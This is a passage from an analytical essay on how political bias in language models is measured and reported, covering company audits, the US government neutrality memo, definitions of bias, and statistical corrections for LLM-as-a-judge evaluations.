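| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

*A dash means that Anthropic's text gives no figure.*

The test conditions may explain some of the differences. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell them to be balanced on political topics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. The five- or six-point gap between Claude and GPT-5 could therefore come from the instructions rather than the models.

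Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading itself and a related model, so Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness. But two graders that each rate about 90% of pairs even-handed, roughly the average score in the table, would agree on 82% of pairs by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²).

The graders also applied the standard differently, and they disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether giving one side such an answer counts as unequal treatment.

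Symmetry is also the wrong standard for questions on which the evidence favours one side. If one user asks for research showing that people are warming the climate, and another asks for research showing that they are not, an honest answer to the first will cite stronger evidence. A grader that scores answers on symmetry would penalise that honesty. The method works best where people disagree about values, or where a user openly asks for a one-sided essay.

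Other researchers keep a text the same and change only who is in it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) presents models with legally equivalent international conflicts that involve different countries, and uses control pairs to separate the effect of the countries from other variation in the answers. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest effect. They rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises greatly reduced both models' scores, so much of the unequal treatment came from whether they engaged with the scenario at all.

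*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used a similar approach with the names of politicians, countries and companies, and collected 1.9 billion data points. Models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, but instruction tuning reduced the biases. In the questionnaire studies, instruction tuning moved models to the left. Both findings could hold, because training could push a model's own answers to policy questions and its treatment of named people in opposite directions. Neither finding shows that instruction tuning makes models more or less politically biased in general.

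### Everyday requests

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models instead wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. Researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal in question and compared the results with the positions of the parties in Sweden's 2026 election. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The study measured bias relative to the range of parties in one country, so a text in the middle of that range could be well to one side in another country.

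Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and gave them to five newer models from other companies. Three AI judges labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label for 883 conversations.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
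| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

Most answers were neutral, and every model had more liberal answers than conservative ones. Grok's net lean was close to that of the original answers, but about a third of its answers were liberal or conservative, compared with about a fifth of the originals. The net figures don't show this difference, just as an estimator's bias doesn't measure its variance.

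The labels are open to question. The judges agreed only modestly (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, so each judged some answers from its own family, although the paper describes them as coming from companies with no model in the comparison. The judges also applied the label "conservative" to 59.4% of Grok's answers to 66 prompts about alternate histories involving the Nazis. The answers given that label make up roughly a third of all Grok's conservative ones, and they are doubtful evidence about its position in present-day US politics.

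Slanted answers don't necessarily change users' minds. In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. Some first discussed a proposal for three minutes with a model the researchers had identified as especially liberal or conservative on that issue. When the models behaved naturally, they had no detectable effect on people's views (−0.2 percentage points). When the researchers secretly instructed them to argue for one side, the effect was 10.6 points larger. The experiment can't rule out small effects that build up over months of use, but it suggests that hidden instructions are a greater danger than a model's default leaning.

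### Neutrality as a condition of US government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets requirements for the language models the US government buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply it. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

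This rule concerns developers' intentions, but the audits measure only models' outputs. A model could lean left on every questionnaire because of its training data, without anyone intending it. Another part of the same principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which seems to cover the outputs themselves. The memo does not explain how far an unintended leaning would violate the rule.

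The memo also requires no particular test and sets no passing score. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user resources and a way to report violations. An agency may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the memo mentions pairs of political prompts as one possible method. It tells agencies to write contracts that they can terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise. A Department of Energy letter (2026) passes the two principles on to the department's purchasing staff.

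Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only where practicable. Self-evaluation is especially problematic when each company chooses its own standard. OpenAI's 0.01% is an estimated share of all ChatGPT responses, while Anthropic's 94% measures equal treatment in pairs of test prompts, so an agency can't tell from these figures which company's model is more neutral.

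The two principles can also conflict. As Brookings notes, the executive order's description of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study and debate both, so a truthful summary of their work may have to use them. A purchasing officer would then have to decide whether the model was reporting research or promoting an ideology, and that decision could depend on the officer's own politics.

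### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is a political position, and refusing to take a position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. These arguments show that no answer is neutral by every standard, but a chatbot can still meet a particular standard, such as refusing requests from both sides equally often.

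One technical argument is that a model that is neutral on average could still be biased in particular cases, because its outputs are partly random. A statistician would call this variance and would say the model has no bias, since its average position is neutral. A one-sided answer may still mislead the person who reads it, which is a good reason to reduce the variance. That requires making the model more consistent, whereas shifting its average position would introduce a bias.

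Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, labelling slanted answers and encouraging a variety of chatbots with different leanings. Each has a drawback. For example, refusal withholds information that people may need, and presenting every viewpoint can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

Two of the eight standards conflict directly. Under "uniform neutrality", a model gives everyone the same answer. Under "reflective neutrality", it mirrors each user's own leaning. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the models' answers moved to the right for Republicans, which violated uniform neutrality but brought the models closer to reflective neutrality. OpenAI rejects mirroring, and its evaluation penalises answers that amplify the user's stance. The company argues that people will use ChatGPT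 to explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective.

The companies argue that they need a workable definition because developers can't train a model towards a standard they haven't specified, and a measurable standard lets them check whether a change has helped. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that different measures might give quite different results. It has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can test or replace them. Brookings complains that OpenAI doesn't provide enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its evaluation, which makes OpenAI's choice of standard harder to challenge.

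This case is compatible with Fisher and colleagues' argument as long as companies present their scores as compliance with a stated rule. It is weaker when they call the result objective, because people can accept the measurements and still reject the rule. Fisher and colleagues asked models for opinions about rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. They counted this as a departure from the desired behaviour, though it would have been a success on a test that rewards opposing perspectives.

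## What a clearer vocabulary changes in method design and evaluation

AI companies' scores for political bias are one example of claims about bias that are hard to compare. A standards agency, two legal technology specialists and several groups of social scientists have proposed ways to make such claims easier to compare.

### Three existing proposals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI bias into three kinds in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups, even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and systematic errors in data or algorithms. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use a system.

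This division was meant to help people look for causes outside the training data, and it does. But it sorts biases by their source, not by the standard they depart from. If a reward model favours long answers, annotators may have mistaken length for effort (a human bias), or the training data may have contained too few good short answers (a statistical bias). Identifying the source doesn't establish how much weight the model should give to length.

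Official definitions also differ. Schwartz and colleagues quote one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". The notes to *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) give another ISO definition, "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". Bathroom scales that add two kilograms to everyone's weight are biased only in the first sense, since they treat everyone alike. A perfect spam filter makes no errors, but it is biased in the second sense because it treats spam differently from other mail.

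Emory and Grossman wrote the primer to help lawyers and judges separate three meanings of "bias". "Positive-tendency bias" is a useful leaning towards an intended result, such as autocorrect's preference for "the" over "teh". Statistical bias is inaccuracy in a model or its data, and discriminatory bias is harmful or unfair treatment of protected groups. They illustrate the difference between positive-tendency and discriminatory bias with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who uses it secretly is cheating, but students may use an identical die if their teacher has openly challenged them to roll as many sixes as possible, so examining the die would not reveal which use was unfair.

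The primer also states that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. If that were true, a developer who had removed every inaccuracy could conclude that no discrimination remained. One counterexample is the lender whose model accurately predicts repayment but passes on the effects of discrimination by employers. Another is the legal concept of disparate impact, which the primer itself describes as the discriminatory effect of a practice that looks neutral. A practice can have this effect without making any inaccurate predictions.

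Social scientists developed measurement theory to study things they cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a concept, such as a patient's need for care, from the procedure that turns it into a number. A procedure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if the results capture the concept. The paper describes reliability as roughly analogous to statistical precision, and validity as roughly analogous to unbiasedness.

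The analogy is only rough because an estimator can be unbiased for the wrong quantity. US health-care programmes use models to pick patients for extra help, and many of these models treat the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. People with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access. In one model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. A model that predicted costs without error would have the same fault.

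*Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) separates four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. In Anthropic's political test, the concept is political bias, the definition is equal help for paired requests, the instruments are the prompts and the AI grader, and one of the measurements is Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 94%. Someone who thinks requests about climate science deserve unequal answers disputes the definition, while someone who distrusts a Claude model as a grader disputes an instrument and might be satisfied by a different grader.

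Keeping the levels apart also helps people outside machine learning contribute. Wallach and colleagues describe a measure of demeaning text that counts specific language patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. People with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational". Training annotators to apply the original list more accurately would not address that objection.

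### A statement to replace "X is biased"

None of these proposals supplies a sentence that a researcher could write in place of "X is biased". The following template combines their distinctions with the statistical difference between an estimand and an estimator, and with the controls that experiments on AI judges needed:

*As a guide to [quantity] in [population], [estimator] departs from [standard], which [someone] chose, by [amount]. [Comparison] separates this effect from other explanations.*

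The table fills it in for an invented claim that an AI judge is biased.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of a chatbot's medical answers that are safe |
| Standard, and who chose it | A checklist that three doctors wrote for the developer |
| Population | Answers to questions that adult users asked in May |
| Estimator | The share of those answers that the AI judge passes |
| Comparison | Doctors' verdicts on a random sample of 200 of the same answers |

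The claim could then read: "The AI judge passed 80% of the answers to adult users' medical questions in May. Doctors applied the developer's checklist to a random sample of 200 of these answers and passed 70%." The doctors' figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the judge is probably too lenient, but by an uncertain amount. Readers can accept both numbers and still argue that the checklist ignores some dangers.

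A claim about unfairness needs the same parts, but the quantity is usually a difference between groups, and the researcher has to argue for the standard. For example, a researcher might measure that a judge wrongly fails 12% of good answers in one dialect and 5% in another. To call this difference unfair, the researcher also has to explain why the rates should be equal and who would suffer if they were not.

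### Choosing the repair

Different faults call for different repairs, and each repair needs its own test.

| Fault | Repair | How to test the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator misses its quantity on average | A different formula, or a correction for known errors | Apply it to cases with known answers |
| The sample differs from the population | Reweighting, or new participants | Compare the result with data from the population |
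| A group is treated worse than a defended standard allows | A change aimed at that treatment | Report results for each group |
| The system pursues the wrong target | A new objective, or a new question to annotators | Measure success against the intended target |

More data would make the health-care model better at predicting costs, and reweighting would make its patient sample more representative. Neither would make costs a good measure of need, so the developers would have to predict something closer to health instead.

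Group-level tests also have limits because, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, US disability law often concerns individuals. A hiring test may "screen out" a person whose disability lowers their score, even if disabled and non-disabled applicants do equally well on average. A developer who compared only the averages would miss this, but the employer might still have to offer that person another way to take the test.

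In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which its true accuracy was 80.54%. An auditor who checked only the answers the model was least sure of would probably underestimate this figure. The researchers instead grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, sampled at random within each group and weighted the results by group size. This gives an unbiased estimate even if the stated confidence is unreliable, because they used it only to form the groups.

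With 200 checked answers, dividing the checks equally between the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while dividing them in proportion to group size gave 2.46 points. Both methods had almost no estimator bias, but the equal split used too many checks on small groups. An auditor who called the equal-split result "biased" might look for better checkers, even though moving checks between groups would cut the mean squared error by about 71%.

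### Correcting a judge's known errors

Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of a model's answers. From answers that people have already labelled, the developer knows that it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

0.70 = 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) ≈ 0.67

Out of 1,000 answers, about 667 are good, and the judge passes 600 of them. It also passes 100 of the 333 bad ones, for a total of 700. The raw pass rate is therefore 70%, about 3 points higher than the true rate of about 67%.

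*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which comes from 1978 research on medical screening tests, and shows that the direction of the error depends on the model being judged. With the rates above, the raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are good, and too low when more are. The judge also makes models look more alike than they are. If 40% of one model's answers are good and 90% of another's are, their raw scores are 54% and 84%, so a 50-point gap shrinks to 30.

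The correction removes bias but increases variance, because it divides by 0.60 and relies on estimates of the judge's error rates. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, half of them good, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 57% to 76%. The interval for the raw rate, which ignores the judge's errors, is much narrower, at about 67.2% to 72.8%, but lies just above the true value of 66.7%. In simulations with the same error rates and sample sizes, Lee and colleagues found that raw intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

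In this example, the corrected estimate still has a larger mean squared error than the raw one (0.0023 against 0.0013), because the raw bias happens to be small. If only 40% of the answers were good, the raw score would be off by 14 points and the correction would clearly reduce the error. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't assume that the raw bias is small.

In the first case, a simpler design would do better still. If the developer ignored the judge and had people label a random 200 of the answers, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points instead of 9.5. Choi and colleagues worked out when a judge reduces the human labelling needed for a given precision. It did so for only 6 of 56 judge-model pairings on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a test that includes images. Lee and colleagues found no advantage from using any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between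 two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did help on an easier benchmark.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many human labels it will save. If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct is 80% accurate but can't tell good answers from bad. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 judged a small Llama model's answers with 89% accuracy and would have reduced the labels needed by about 31%.

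### When one correction does not fit two models

A developer may save money by estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every model. This fails if the error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both give good answers two-thirds of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers from each. It also passes 50% of the bad answers from the first model, which is its own, and 30% of those from the second. The raw scores are about 77% and 70%. Correcting both scores with the second model's error rates gives 78% and 67%, which widens the gap between two equally good models from 7 points to 11.

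Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction therefore moved the estimate further from the truth, and the whole interval was on the wrong side of zero.

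Another method starts from human labels for each model and refines them with the judge's verdicts, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is unreliable. This method put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also did not contain the true difference. Fiedler recommends that researchers state what they are estimating, report the judge's error rates for each model, and weaken their conclusions when those rates are poor or differ between models.

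Lee and colleagues say that their estimator "remains unbiased" when the share of good answers changes between the labelled data and the test. This is correct if the judge's error rates stay the same and the labelled set is large. Fiedler's biology results show what can happen when the error rates change. So even a statistically exact use of "unbiased" can mislead a reader who overlooks the assumption behind it.

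### Why the formula cannot repair gold labels

The rates of 90% and 30% come from comparing the judge with human labels, so the corrected 67% estimates the share of answers that the human annotators would pass. Suppose specialists examined the 667 answers that the annotators consider good and found serious mistakes in 167 of them. By the specialists' standard, only 50% of the answers would be good. More labels from the original annotators would narrow the interval around 67% without moving it toward 50%, because the annotators would keep missing the same mistakes.

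Specialists could check a sample, estimate the annotators' error rates and apply the correction a second time. The specialists' verdicts would then be the standard, so any mistakes the specialists shared would remain. Eventually the developer has to defend a standard in some other way, such as by citing the specialists' training or physically testing the answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

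Some questions have no single correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider raters who think both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonably describe a comment but have to choose one. Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 40% consider it clearly harmless and 30% could accept either label. If the last group always picks "not toxic", 30% of raters choose "toxic". If raters may select every label they find reasonable, 60% select "toxic". A filter that removes comments above 50% would remove this one only in the second case, even though the raters hold the same opinions in both.

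Ambiguity in human ratings can affect which judge a developer chooses. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for this ambiguity. They add that corrections built on human ratings have the same problem. Before correcting a judge, developers should therefore decide whether they want to know what raters chose, what raters would accept or what a policy forbids.

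### Three claims rewritten

Choi and colleagues write that "position, self-preference, knowledge, and format bias" can influence AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a similar list. Each of these faults needs a different experiment, although the shared word "bias" makes them look like versions of one problem. In the table, "knowledge bias" is taken to mean errors that come from gaps in the judge's knowledge.

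| Original term | Rewritten claim | Experiment it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The judge changes its choice in a stated share of pairs when the answers swap places | Show every pair in both orders |
| Self-preference bias | The judge accepts its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong ones from other models | Replace its answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions |
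| Knowledge bias | The judge accepts more wrong answers to questions it cannot answer itself | Compare questions it can and cannot answer, matched for how hard people find them |
| Format bias | The judge chooses bullet points more often than the intended readers do | Show the judge and those readers the same content in two formats |

Only the first experiment can do without a judgment about quality, because swapping two answers cannot make either of them better.

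The second claim to rewrite is Xiao and colleagues' statement that RLHF has an "inherent algorithmic bias". Their proof supports this version without an experiment: "Even with a perfect reward model, the RLHF optimum generally does not give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them." A claim about a real chatbot would be: "After RLHF, the chatbot expresses a view held by 30% of US adults in only 10% of its replies." To test that, researchers would survey US adults on questions without a correct answer, then classify the opinions in the chatbot's replies before and after training.

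The third is Hägele and colleagues' use of "the bias term" for misspecified goals and reward hacking, neither of which their experiments measured. A testable version would be that when the training objective is wrong by a known amount, larger models follow it more closely and so miss the intended target more consistently. Researchers could train scheduling assistants of several sizes, reward all of them for leaving 10 minutes between meetings, and measure how far their gaps are from both 10 minutes and the intended 30. The claim would be false if larger models left longer gaps than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned from other text that people need time between meetings.

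### Objections to changing the vocabulary

One objection is that people will never agree on the standards. Schwartz and colleagues report, for example, that US federal appeals courts disagree about whether someone who alleges disparate impact must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Enforcement agencies have a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of one group and 42% of another, the ratio of 0.84 passes. But with 10,000 applicants in each group, the same difference would be far too large to attribute to chance.

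The template requires researchers to name the standard they used, not to agree on one. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that hiding them in mathematics excludes the people most affected. Naming a standard won't settle such a dispute, and it can make one side's definition look official. In a public comment to NIST, Zajko objected that a draft defined "societal bias" as a by-product of human cognition, a definition from social psychology that does not reflect how sociologists understand the term. But because the draft's definition was clear, Zajko could dispute it specifically.

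New terms can be misused as easily as old ones, as the dispute over "incoherence" showed. "Positive-tendency bias" adds another meaning to a word that already has many, and researchers could come to treat "validity" as a formality. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and needs critical argument. The template has the same weakness, since someone could fill in every part and still use poor gold labels. But the completed template would list those labels, so a critic would know what to check.

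The most persuasive objection to narrower terms is that a broad word brings different fields together. An engineer who searches for "AI bias" may find the legal duty to accommodate disabled applicants, which a search for "estimator error" would miss. NIST used the term's breadth to argue that engineers should look beyond their data and consider institutions. This is a reason to keep "bias" in titles, search terms and general discussion, where it helps people find each other's work. It is a weaker reason to use the word alone when reporting a result, because the reader then has to choose a remedy. Researchers could define the fault fully once and use a short name afterwards, which would add only a sentence or two to most papers.

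### Whether definitions and reporting rules improve practice

None of the work discussed here shows that better definitions or reporting rules have improved research or made systems safer. Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that explicitly followed the best-known advice on defining bias, so the advice has hardly been tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

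*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) used Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity to develop a measure of stereotypes in search results. This shows that researchers can apply the tests, but not that doing so gave them a better measure than they would otherwise have built. Lee and colleagues' simulations show that correcting a judge can produce intervals that reflect uncertainty more accurately. They don't show that a rule requiring corrections would make researchers collect suitable labels, and Fiedler's results suggest that careless compliance with such a rule could make some comparisons worse.

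Wallach and colleagues caution that the better measurements they call for will not necessarily improve how people develop, use or regulate AI, because the social sciences have repeatedly found that understanding a problem does not automatically improve policy.

A conference could test a reporting rule by asking a random half of authors to complete the template when they submit a paper. Readers who don't know which half a paper came from would then judge whether its conclusions match its measurements. To find out whether the rule changed more than the wording, the readers would also need to record whether the authors added a missing control, collected new labels or withdrew a claim.
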